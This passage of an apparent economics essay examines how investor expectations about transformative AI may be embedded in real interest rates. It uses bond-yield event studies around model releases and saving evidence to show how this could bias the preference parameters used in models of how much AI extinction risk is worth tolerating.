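where W is the capital owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their liking for it. Take ρ = 4%. If θW = 1, the interest rate is 2%, and if AI triples their wealth so that θW = 3, it is 1%. The standard Ramsey rule has no place for θ. Since long-run growth in this model is zero, a modeller who used the rule would read the interest rate itself as ρ, and would report that impatience had dropped from 2% to 1%.

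AI increases capital owners' wealth because it lets capital do the work of employees. Wages also rise in Caballero's model, since workers have more machines to work with, but workers' share of income falls.

The economy reaches this wealthy state only after a period of excessive optimism. If investors valued AI correctly from the start, the economy would stay where it was, with little AI capital. Optimism raises share prices and makes firms build more, and capital owners put off consumption to pay for the construction. The interest rate rises meanwhile. If investors correct their valuations after firms have installed enough capital, share prices fall but the capital stays, and the interest rate settles below its original level. If they correct them too early, the economy returns to its starting point.

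So the sign of A can depend on the maturity of the bond. Suppose the short-term rate is 2%, and investors then come to expect five years at 4% while firms build, followed by 1% for good. Ignoring term premiums, the five-year yield would rise to 4%, but the 20-year yield would fall slightly, to about 1.75%. A modeller who fitted ρ to the five-year yield would make people too impatient, and one who used the 20-year yield would make them a little too patient. (Caballero's own figures are illustrations and not estimates, so the model says little about how big either error would be.)

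### When government debt becomes safer

All of these mechanisms change the safe rate itself. Modellers usually measure that rate with the yield on government bonds, which may not be perfectly safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that expected growth from AI makes American government debt safer, so Treasury yields fall even as the true safe rate rises.

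The government repays its debt out of future budget surpluses, and growth increases tax revenue much more than it increases spending. According to official estimates, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, which benefits bondholders.

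Their calculation assumes that the real interest rate rises roughly one for one with growth in the long run, as the usual theory implies. Even so, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth raises the value of the roughly $32 trillion debt by $1.3 trillion. The article gives two estimates of how far nominal Treasury yields would fall if markets took full account of this: about 0.7 percentage points in one passage and 1.01 in another. They split the larger figure into 0.39 points from lower expected inflation, 0.44 from a smaller term premium and 0.17 from a higher convenience yield, which is the return investors give up to hold an asset as easy to trade as a Treasury bond. A modeller who already subtracts expected inflation would still see a fall of about 0.6 points, and would mistake it for greater patience among investors.

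Uncertainty about AI also raises the value of the debt. By their estimates, one extra point of growth raises that value by 108%, while one point less lowers it by 87%, so bondholders gain from a wider range of outcomes even if average growth stays the same.

Kung and colleagues acknowledge that the argument's weak point is political. Congress could use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003 with the surpluses of the late 1990s. Investors who expect this have less reason to see the debt as safer, and the ordinary effect of growth on the safe rate could then dominate.

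This mechanism would mislead a modeller even if they knew exactly what investors believed about consumption. Putting investors' growth forecast into the Ramsey rule would give the correct *safe* rate, but the modeller would be comparing it with a yield that has moved because of compensation for risk. Removing that compensation from the yield before fitting anything would correct the error.

### When extra consumption stays valuable

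New goods can weaken the effect of growth on interest rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that they could even reverse it. If AI brings much better things to buy, a dollar may be worth more in the future than it is today. People would then save for when the new goods arrive, and interest rates would fall.

A simple way to include this is to let new goods raise the value of an extra unit of spending by n per cent a year, so that

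r = ρ + γg − n

Decker's prediction requires n to be larger than the rise in γg that AI brings. This is easy to imagine for a modest boom. If AI adds half a point to growth and γ = 1, new goods need to add only a little over half a per cent a year to the value of spending. In an explosion of 30% growth with γ = 2, they would have to add 60% a year just to cancel the effect of growth. Because of new goods, a modeller looking at interest rates could therefore miss mild optimism about AI, but would be less likely to miss an expected explosion.

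Extra consumption can also stay valuable because people compare themselves with others, but the effect depends on how they compare. If they care about the *gap* between their consumption and the average, an extra unit is worth as much in a rich society as in a poor one, and growth has no effect on the interest rate. If they care about the *ratio*, an extra unit changes it less in a rich society, so the unit's value falls as fast as it would with γ = 1, and each point of expected growth still adds a point to the rate.

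As Andrews and Farboodi report, an appendix to the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper lists models in which higher growth expectations leave real yields flat or lower them, including some models of both kinds. It also lists models with short-sighted consumers, who do not act on what AI may bring, so the interest rate does not change until AI arrives.

### From mechanism to bias

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and A is their combined effect. If a modeller leaves AI out, the error in ρ has the same sign as A, as long as the yield used for fitting measures the safe rate well. The table gives the sign for each mechanism alone.

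| Mechanism | AI component of the rate | Bias in a fitted ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects to be richer | Positive | Too high |
| People expect extinction and act on it | Positive | Too high |
| Firms compete for funds to invest in AI | Positive while the boom lasts | Too high, mainly at short maturities |
| Households compete for AI labour by owning capital | Positive for bonds; the return on capital falls | Too high from bond rates, too low from saving or the return on capital |
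| Growth becomes more uncertain | Negative | Too low |
| Gains go to owners of risky assets | Negative | Too low |
| AI makes the typical investor poorer | Negative | Too low |
| Wealthy capital owners save more | Positive during the build-up, negative afterwards | Too high at short maturities, too low at long ones |
| Government debt becomes safer | Positive for the true safe rate, but Treasury yields fall | Too low from Treasury yields |
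| New goods keep spending valuable | Reduces the effect of growth, and can reverse it | Smaller, or too low |
| People compare their consumption with others' | Zero or positive, depending on the comparison | None, or too high |
| People do not act on their expectations | Zero | None |

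## Do today's interest rates and saving contain AI expectations?

Real interest rates in the United States are high by recent standards. The 10-year TIPS yield averages 2.78% for October 2026, up from 2.18% in June, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields Boring But Valuable* (2026) reports that the 30-year TIPS yield was 3.05% in mid-July, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced that bond in 2010. If investors expect transformative AI and act on that expectation, these yields include the AI component, A.

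A modeller who kept γ and g fixed and calibrated in June and again in October would find that ρ had risen by 0.6 percentage points. It is hard to believe that people became that much more impatient in four months. Expected inflation doesn't explain the rise either, since TIPS yields are already real. In September, Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that real rates also accounted for most of the rise in ordinary 10-year yields since late February. Some belief or premium must have changed, though the change may have had nothing to do with AI.

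### How large a chance of AI does the rate allow?

Suppose ρ cannot be negative. The formula for the interest rate with AI in it then puts a ceiling on what investors can believe:

h + q(1 − J^(−γ)) ≤ r − γg₀

If AI brings either extinction or unlimited abundance, J^(−γ) is zero, and the right-hand side is the largest value that h + q can take. The table gives that value in percentage points a year, using the October 10-year yield and the July 30-year yield.

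| Expected growth without AI | γ = 1, 10-year | γ = 1, 30-year | γ = 2, 10-year | γ = 2, 30-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.78 | 2.05 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| 1.4% | 1.38 | 1.65 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1.8% | 0.98 | 1.25 | −0.82 | −0.55 |

With γ = 1 and growth of 1.8%, the long-run American average, the 30-year yield is consistent with a combined chance of up to 1.25% a year. Over the life of the bond, that adds up to a 31% chance, so the limit is less restrictive than it sounds. If AI would only double consumption, the ceiling on q is twice as high.

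The limit that the 30-year yield places on A is still low enough to rule out some views. Chow and colleagues cite surveys in which machine-learning researchers gave a median date of about 2060 for AI that outperforms humans at every task. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad at 10%. If AI is equally likely to arrive in every year, these answers imply an h of about 0.2% and a q of about 1.6%. With γ = 1 and a tenfold rise in consumption for the survivors, A would be about 1.7 points, which is above the limit. If consumption only doubled, A would be 1.0 points, which is within it.

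The ceiling on h + q falls one for one as impatience, ρ, rises. At ρ = 1%, the value that Chow and his co-authors use, the 10-year yield leaves no room for AI and the 30-year yield leaves a quarter of a percentage point. Any term or liquidity premium in the yield lowers the ceiling further. But if AI also depresses the rate in some way, for example because investors fear a slump that they would survive, h + q could be above the ceiling and no one could tell from the yield.

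Comparing the two maturities also gives some information about timing. In July the 10-year yield averaged 2.35%, so a 30-year yield of 3.05% implies a rate of about 3.4% for the last 20 years. With γ = 1, that would allow an h + q of 0.55% a year in the first decade and 1.6% a year afterwards. Investors who expected transformative AI in the late 2030s would produce a pattern like this, but so would investors who only wanted compensation for tying up their money for longer, so an upward slope alone is weak evidence.

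### The risk-free rate puzzle

A probability can't be negative, so the bottom right of the table shows that some assumption is wrong. With γ = 2 and growth of 1.8%, ordinary growth alone implies a rate of 3.6%, before accounting for impatience or AI. Actual rates are lower, which the economist Philippe Weil named the risk-free rate puzzle in 1989.

The puzzle long predates investors' interest in AI. In the data that Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott assembled in 1985, safe short-term American debt returned about 0.8% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. For the same years, the rule with γ = 2 and no impatience predicts 3.3%, which is 2.5 points too high even after the allowance for uncertainty. A modeller who uses γ = 2 today and treats the whole gap between rule and yield as A would attribute this older discrepancy to AI.

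Economists have proposed many solutions, and each one changes the ceiling. With γ = 2, the allowances for ordinary uncertainty and rare disasters from Arrow and colleagues' panel would together raise the 10-year ceiling at 1.8% growth from −0.82 to between 0.64 and 1.04. So someone who believes that γ is 2 has to decide how much investors fear wars and depressions before judging whether the yield could reflect AI expectations.

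This makes the ceiling a poor tool for calibration. It depends on γ and ρ, the parameters the modeller hoped to get from the interest rate. It is more useful for comparing dates. At the end of 2022 the 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and with γ = 1 and 1.8% growth the ceiling was −0.2. The yield has since risen by almost 1.5 percentage points, so the ceiling is now clearly above zero. The yield is also slightly above the 2.8% that Chow and colleagues' forum post gave for a world without AI, but far below the 5.9% it gave for a world that expects AI. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin, who co-wrote the post, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

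### Do growth expectations reach long-term rates at all?

Everything so far assumes that investors who expect faster growth demand higher real rates. Several earlier studies found only a modest relationship between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. Andrews and Farboodi point out that those studies used short-term rates, different stand-ins for expected inflation, or both.

Chow and colleagues tried to do better on both counts. They compared yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher real yields preceded faster growth. But the sample is small. The American data begin in 1999 and the comparison ends in 2022, so only four year-end yields have a full 20 years of growth after them, and those four periods overlap almost entirely. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

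They then looked at changes in expectations and found that real rates tended to rise when surveyed forecasters raised their long-term growth forecasts. Both could have been reacting to something else, so they also looked at bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth without changing how patient people are. Real rates rose after these too. Few countries have inflation-linked bonds, so they also estimated real rates in 89 countries over 30 years by subtracting professional forecasters' long-term inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. The results were similar.

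This is decent evidence that A would be positive if investors came to expect somewhat faster growth for everyone. But the evidence comes from ordinary fluctuations in growth, and nobody has observed how bond markets behave when investors expect 30% growth or extinction.

### What happens to yields when AI news arrives?

If investors' beliefs about AI affect interest rates, rates should move when those beliefs change. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025.

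They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. The early start matters because outsiders often see a model before the public does. More than half of the releases fell in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and a simple average would count some days several times. They therefore used a regression in which each day's change in yield is the sum of the effects of all nearby releases.

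Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted at least six weeks after it.

Bond yields move for many reasons, and with 30 dates some pattern could easily appear by chance. The authors therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year, and checked how often those produced a change as large as the real one. This test would be unreliable if laboratories time their releases in response to each other, so they also kept the release dates fixed and shifted the record of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days.

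They also sorted the releases by whether forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear moved earlier or later. These forecasts come from users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the resulting p-values for the 10-year TIPS yield. A p-value of 0.05 means that a change at least this extreme would occur about one time in twenty if releases had no connection with yields.

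| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | Random dates | Below 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | Shifted yields | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | Random dates | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | Shifted yields | 0.67 | 0.81 |

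The fall is concentrated in the releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner. Within 15 days either side of a release, the 10-year TIPS yield also tended to fall more the more forecasters brought their dates forward, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In the longer windows, the correlation drops to 0.22 and could well be due to chance.

Other checks mostly support the result. It does not depend on any one release, or on the pair in March 2023 that came days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. If the two or three dates whose removal weakens the result most are dropped, yields still fall, but the result is no longer statistically significant. It also holds after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, at least for long maturities. Corporate bond yields fell in the same way. Share prices barely reacted, even those of the chip maker Nvidia.

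Oddly, yields did not rise around the 13 releases that disappointed forecasters. The authors suggest these releases were not really bad news. Metaculus users also forecast whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, and that probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 around the others. This evidence is thin, because by late 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and could hardly rise further.

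### Could beliefs have changed by that much?

The earlier estimates of how much an average release changes beliefs come from a model in which everyone shares the gains from AI. The estimated change is 0.049 points of expected growth or 0.098 points of yearly probability, which adds up over 30 releases to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi say these estimates may seem surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions are implausible.

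The level of interest rates gives another reason for doubt. Investors can't cut a probability by 2.93 points unless they start with at least that much. Yet at the end of 2022 a 30-year real rate of 1.6% left no space for any such probability, with γ = 1, ordinary growth of 1.8% and no impatience. The reading in terms of growth has a similar problem, since subtracting 1.47 points from 1.8% would leave an economy that hardly grows. Either investors revised their beliefs back up between releases, or the yields fell for some other reason. (A test based on the relative prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds also rejects the idea that changes in the probability of extreme outcomes are the whole explanation.)

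The authors consider explanations in which gains go to people who don't hold bonds, wealthy people save more, or government debt becomes safer. They have direct evidence only on the last. If AI news made American debt safer, insurance against a government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but its price showed no strong pattern. That counts somewhat against the explanation, though Kung and colleagues' version also works through inflation and term premiums, which such insurance doesn't cover.

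### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise with more models. Almost all the releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study were of closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The new sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones.

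Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. TIPS yields moved less, falling by 0.07 to 0.10 points and rising by 0.07 to 0.09. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. The evidence for the rise around open releases is weaker. For TIPS, its p-values range from 0.08 to 0.19, and in some of the robustness tests the rise is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields.

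If the difference is real, investors cannot be reacting to AI progress alone. Forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release, and neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the frontier explains the difference. Björkegren suggests that investors may care who will receive the gains, or that open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the forecast of general AI earlier and those that moved it later, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. The two results may be compatible, because if faster progress lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, a sample with equal numbers of both would show no difference on average. Björkegren's separate estimates for closed and open models point in those directions but are extremely imprecise. This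 account does not easily explain why Andrews and Farboodi get similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open.

The size of the correction to make when fitting ρ depends on which releases are in the sample. Closed releases alone suggest that AI news has lowered real yields a good deal since 2022, while the full set suggests that it has barely changed them.

### Did AI raise the long-run real rate?

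Over the same period, interest rates as a whole rose. Christensen and Rudebusch study the natural rate of interest, r*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They measure it as the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Using four models that strip premiums out of bond yields, they estimate that r* rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points from the low points of 2020 and 2021 to September 2025.

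Many economists and some Federal Reserve officials have attributed part of this rise to AI. To test the idea, the paper adds up the changes in r* over the three days centered on each of 26 AI releases. It does the same for 52 pieces of news about government budgets and for the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. The table gives the average over the four models.

| Days included | Change in r*, percentage points |
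|---|---|
| All days since the low point | +1.16 |
| Around budget news | +0.23 |
| Around AI releases | −0.28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 |

In every model r* fell around AI releases, by between 0.23 and 0.35 points. The statistical evidence is moderate: on average, changes on these days were significantly negative at the 10% level in three of the four models, and at the 5% level in one. The three-day windows leave less time for unrelated news than Andrews and Farboodi's windows of 31 and 61 days, so it is reassuring that both studies find declines. They are not independent, however, because they use nearly the same list of releases. (Christensen and Rudebusch corrected one date, moving Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024.)

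The size of the fall depends heavily on which interest rate is measured. Over the same AI days, the ordinary 10-year TIPS yield fell by nearly one percentage point in total. That yield also covers the next five years, which r* leaves out. But even the TIPS yield for years five to ten alone fell by about 0.6 points, more than twice as much as r*. If these models are right, a large part of the change in yields around AI releases is a change in premiums.

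The three kinds of news together account for a fall of about 0.3 points. An increase of about 1.4 points happened on other days, and the authors call the rise a puzzle. They suggest looking at global causes, since r* seems to have risen in many countries.

### What an event study can say about the AI component

Event studies measure how news changes A, but the error in a fitted parameter depends on the level of A. For example, investors may already have expected a lot from AI in 2022, so that A was 1.5 points then and news has since reduced it to 1.2. Or A may have started at zero and now be −0.3. An event study would find the same fall of 0.3 points in both cases, but a modeller who ignored AI would overestimate ρ by 1.2 points in the first case and underestimate it by 0.3 in the second.

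Even the total change is uncertain. The windows around AI releases cover 75 of the 1,431 trading days in Christensen and Rudebusch's sample, or about 5%. Investors also learn about AI from company earnings, rumours and their own use of the models. Christensen and Rudebusch accept that this learning may shift expectations more diffusely than a release does, and their AI total would exclude those shifts.

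Adding up the windows can also overstate AI's lasting effect on yields. Suppose investors know that an impressive model will probably come out soon, and that yields will fall when it does. Each day without a release is then a small disappointment, and yields should edge up. If investors' expectations are right on average, these small rises cancel the falls, and AI has no lasting effect on yields even though the windows add up to a large negative number. The total represents a lasting change only if AI news kept surprising investors in the same direction for three years. That may have happened, since forecasters did come to expect general AI sooner over the period, but the studies of yields do not establish it.

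An event study answers the earlier objection that bond traders have never thought about AI. If releases of AI models move the yields of Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI companies, then some investors with enough money to affect prices are changing their plans because of AI. Andrews and Farboodi make a claim of about this strength, that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their evidence doesn't settle whether A is positive today. The samples of all three studies end in 2025, so they can't show whether AI played any part in the rise of real yields during 2026.

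### Do people who fear a catastrophe save less?

Bond prices reflect the beliefs of bond traders. Household saving is a separate and in principle simpler source of evidence, because researchers could ask people both what they expect of AI and how much they save. But AI polls seldom include questions about saving, and showing a causal link between expectations and saving would require repeated interviews with the same people. National figures have not provided useful evidence so far. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support in saving rates for the various explanations of why AI news lowers interest rates.

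The closest precedent is the fear of nuclear war. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod reported that private saving in the United States after the Second World War was lower when the Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves the clock closer to midnight when its editors think the danger has grown. The clock had moved only about a dozen times by 1986, so many other things that changed over the same decades could explain the pattern.

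Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared countries instead, using opinion polls. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the net private saving rate was about 4.1 points lower. This effect is large, but the theory allows for it. Suppose the people who thought war likely put the risk at 5% a year and everyone else put it at zero. Raising the first group's share by 10 points would then increase the average perceived risk by half a percentage point a year. That extra risk would lead the household in the earlier example, which was spreading its savings over 50 years, to start by spending 13% more. The study's weakness is that countries also differ in their pensions, taxes and growth.

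Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod surveyed Americans as the Cold War was ending and reported in 1993 that reduced expectations of nuclear war were associated with increased saving. But respondents were describing their own reasons, and someone who feels more secure about the world may also feel more secure about her job.

Studies of ordinary mortality have better designs, because something outside people's control can change their chance of dying. When AIDS treatment became available in parts of Malawi, people living nearby could expect to live longer. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler (2018) found that these people saved more and spent more on education, even those who did not have HIV and so got no direct medical benefit. This is probably the most convincing evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. But AIDS was a danger they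 could see all around them, and people who die of it can leave their savings to their children, which is impossible after extinction.

If fear of nuclear war reduced saving, it should also have affected interest rates. Mehra and Prescott made a similar point in 1988 in reply to Thomas Rietz, who had argued that fear of rare disasters explained why safe interest rates were so low. They wrote that the perceived danger of nuclear war must have been low before 1945, and higher before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than after it, but that real interest rates had not moved as Rietz's theory required.

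In Rietz's theory, interest rates fall when the danger rises, because the theory concerns disasters that people survive. Slemrod's argument implies that rates should rise. Nuclear war could have meant either extinction or a ruined economy with survivors, so the two fears may have offset each other's effects on interest rates.

Measurements of real interest rates from those years are also poor. The United States had no inflation-linked bonds, so researchers had to estimate what inflation people expected, and from 1942 to 1951 the Federal Reserve held Treasury yields down to help the government borrow. Fear of nuclear war could easily have changed real rates by half a percentage point without researchers noticing.

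## How much does the error change the risk a model tolerates?

Suppose beliefs about AI account for half a percentage point of the interest rate, and a modeller overlooks them when fitting preferences to that rate. In one of Jones's models, the modeller will then calculate a tolerated risk, δ*, of 7.1%. If the oversight made the estimate of impatience, ρ, too high, the correct figure is 6.1%, and the modeller is slightly too willing to gamble. The modeller is much too cautious if the estimate of curvature, γ, was too high instead, because the correct figure is then 10.4%.

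The example is hypothetical. The main published models of AI and extinction take their preferences from convention, not from current interest rates.

### Where published models get their preferences

Jones's 2023 paper, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, assumes an effective time preference of 1% a year without giving a source. "Effective" means after subtracting the birth rate, since a planner who counts everyone's wellbeing gives more weight to a future with more people. The paper uses values of γ close to 1, 2 and 3, and mentions a large economic literature that concentrates on values above 1.

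*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) sets γ at 2 and multiplies wellbeing by 0.99 for each year of delay, which amounts to a ρ of about 1%. It again cites no source for either number.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the tolerated risk for four values of ρ between 0.2% and 5% and four values of γ between 0.7 and 2. For γ they cite studies from 1988 and 2006. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use ρ = 2% and γ = 1.5, which they describe as central estimates from macroeconomics. The studies they cite for a γ above 1 also date from 1988 to 2006. Climate economists also borrow their values. For example, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* takes its main values, ρ = 1.1% and γ = 1.35, from the average of what economists recommend.

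These numbers could not have come from fitting the simple Ramsey rule to today's safe yields. With each paper's own figure for ordinary growth, the rule gives an interest rate of 5% for Jones's 2023 paper (with γ = 2) and for Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and 5.6% for Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, compared with a 10-year TIPS yield of 2.78% in October 2026.

A conventional value can still reflect an old belief if economists chose it to match the interest rates of their day. But a value from a study published in 2006 or earlier cannot reflect anything investors have learned about AI since ChatGPT appeared, and few investors were thinking about transformative AI before then. It is more likely to reflect fear of nuclear war. A model that adds only AI risk would not count that fear twice, though it would wrongly treat it as impatience.

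The definition of ρ is a more immediate problem. Growiec and Prettner note that a discount rate may include people's fear of extinction, and Jones suggests putting extinction risks other than AI into the discount factor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let ρ include natural, unavoidable extinction risk. That risk should add very little, since they cite an estimate below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.0001 percentage points. If someone replaced their ρ of 2% with a value fitted to current bond yields, it could also include fear of AI catastrophe, the risk that policy in their model is meant to reduce.

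So the circularity is mostly a problem for people who update these models with current interest rates. How much it would distort the results depends on the model.

### A model in which impatience cancels out

In Jones's simpler model, which is static, society chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, but all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever.

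Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of use is worthwhile as long as

v < (growth from another year of use) / (extinction risk from another year of use)

The right-hand side is 10% / 1% = 10. For the average American, v is about 6 today, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, v rises, and society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

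This condition does not contain ρ. Extinction destroys all future years and growth improves all of them, so discounting shrinks the loss and the gain in the same proportion. The risk the model tolerates is therefore the same however much ρ reflects expectations about AI.

An error in γ changes the best total risk, because γ determines how quickly v rises with consumption. With γ = 1, consumption has to rise about 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years of use. With γ = 2, it has to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years. This is why the best total risk is one in three when γ = 1 and only about 4% when γ = 2. If the true γ is 1.75 and the modeller uses 2, the result is 4.4% instead of 5.6%.

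If each year of use carries a 2% chance of extinction, the right-hand side is 5. This is less than 6, so for any γ of at least 1, society should not use the AI at all.

### The formula for tolerated risk

Jones's other model is the comparison of two futures that defines δ*, with births and deaths included. The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year, so a year's weight depends on ρ and on how many people will be there to enjoy it. The weight falls at a yearly rate of

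d = ρ − b + m

where b is the birth rate and m the death rate. With ρ − b = 1% and m = 1%, d is 2%.

Jones's equations become easier to read if we work out how much an average future year is worth, giving each year its proper weight. If consumption grows at rate g forever, that value, again in years of today's consumption, is

W(g) = v + g / (d + (γ − 1)g)

Here v is the value of a year at today's living standard, and the fraction is the value that growth adds. With γ = 2 and ordinary growth of 2%, W = 6 + 0.02/0.04 = 6.5. Growth of 10% raises W to 6.83. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, because W cannot exceed v + 1/(γ − 1).

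If AI leaves the death rate unchanged, the tolerated risk is

δ* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI)

which is 1 − 6.5/6.83 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 6.5/7 = 7.1% for infinite consumption. In the infinite case the formula reduces to

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/d)

where g₀ is growth without AI. The first factor, here one in seven, is the risk worth taking for infinite consumption if the economy would otherwise never grow. The second factor, here one half, allows for ordinary growth, which would eventually make people rich anyway.

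### Half a percentage point in the wrong parameter

Suppose the interest rate is 5%, which fits Jones's values exactly (1% + 2 × 2%). This treats the effective time preference as the ρ of the Ramsey rule. Allowing for births would raise the assumed interest rate, but the corrections would be the same size. Suppose also that the AI component, A, makes up half a percentage point of this rate, so that only 4.5% reflects tastes and ordinary growth. If the modeller took γ from elsewhere and solved for ρ, the corrected ρ is 0.5%. If the modeller took ρ from elsewhere and solved for γ, the corrected γ is 1.75.

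The table shows the tolerated risk before and after each correction. It also does this for an AI component of −0.5 points, which would make the corrected ρ 1.5% or the corrected γ 2.25.

| What AI brings | AI ignored | A = +0.5, ρ corrected | A = +0.5, γ corrected | A = −0.5, ρ corrected | A = −0.5, γ corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
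| 10% growth | 4.9% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 36.6% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 28.0% |

If consumption with AI is infinite and the AI component is positive, either correction, lowering ρ or lowering γ, raises the value of an average year *without* AI from 6.5 to 6.57. The result is the same because γ and ρ affect that value only through ρ + γg₀, which the interest rate determines. But the interest rate doesn't determine the value of a year *with* AI. Lowering ρ leaves that value at 7, because infinite consumption arrives immediately and there is no delay to discount. Lowering γ raises it to 7.33, because extra consumption keeps more of its value as people get richer.

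So the gain from AI shrinks from 0.50 to 0.43 if ρ was wrong and grows to 0.76 if γ was wrong, which is why the corrections go in opposite directions. The error in γ matters more because AI's only benefit in this model is very high consumption, whose value depends mainly on γ.

A modeller who fits both parameters at once could make two errors that cancel out. If the modeller had attributed about 0.36 points of the AI component to ρ and 0.14 points to γ, correcting both errors would leave the tolerated risk at 7.1%.

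The size of the AI component is unknown, and event studies don't establish whether it is positive or negative. For infinite consumption, a component of a tenth of a percentage point, about as much as yields moved around an average AI release, would change the tolerated risk from 7.1% to 7.0% or 7.7%, depending on its sign. A component of a full point would change it to 4.8% or 16.7%.

Whether such an error changes the model's recommendation depends on how dangerous the AI is. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites in the 2025 paper, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a positive component of half a point, correcting ρ would not change the recommendation at either level of risk, whether AI brings 10% growth or infinite consumption. Correcting γ would change it in two of the four cases, making a 5% risk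 acceptable in exchange for 10% growth and a 10% risk acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption.

Other disagreements about γ change the tolerated risk more. The estimate of 1.6 from British income taxes would put the tolerated risk for infinite consumption at 13.6%. The estimate of 0.7 from foreign aid would make any risk short of certain extinction acceptable, because wellbeing then has no upper limit.

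A modeller who used an actual yield would have problems before reaching the AI component. With the October yield of 2.78% and γ = 2, the fitted ρ is −1.2%. That makes d negative, so the total value of the future is infinite and the formula has no answer. Fixing ρ at 1% instead gives a γ of 0.89, and again any risk short of certainty is worth taking for infinite consumption. This is the risk-free rate puzzle in another form. The half point attributed to AI beliefs is a small part of the gap between the example's 5% and actual yields.

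### When more patience means more risk

A more patient planner tolerates less risk in the first two rows of the table but more risk in the last row, where the error in ρ matters much more than the error in γ.

The last row assumes that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. This lowers d from 2% to 1.5%, so longer lives alone increase the total value of the future, W/d, by a third. With the corrected ρ of 0.5%, d falls from 1.5% to 1%, and the value increases by half. A patient planner gains more from longer lives because the number of extra people alive grows over the centuries.

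With a larger correction, the results for the two cases differ much more. Jones lowers the effective time preference from 1% to −0.45% to test the effect of giving the distant future much more weight. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the tolerated risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it. A modeller who overlooked an AI component of 1.45 points when fitting ρ would need a correction of the same size, and would have to know whether AI extends life to tell whether the error had raised or lowered the tolerated risk.

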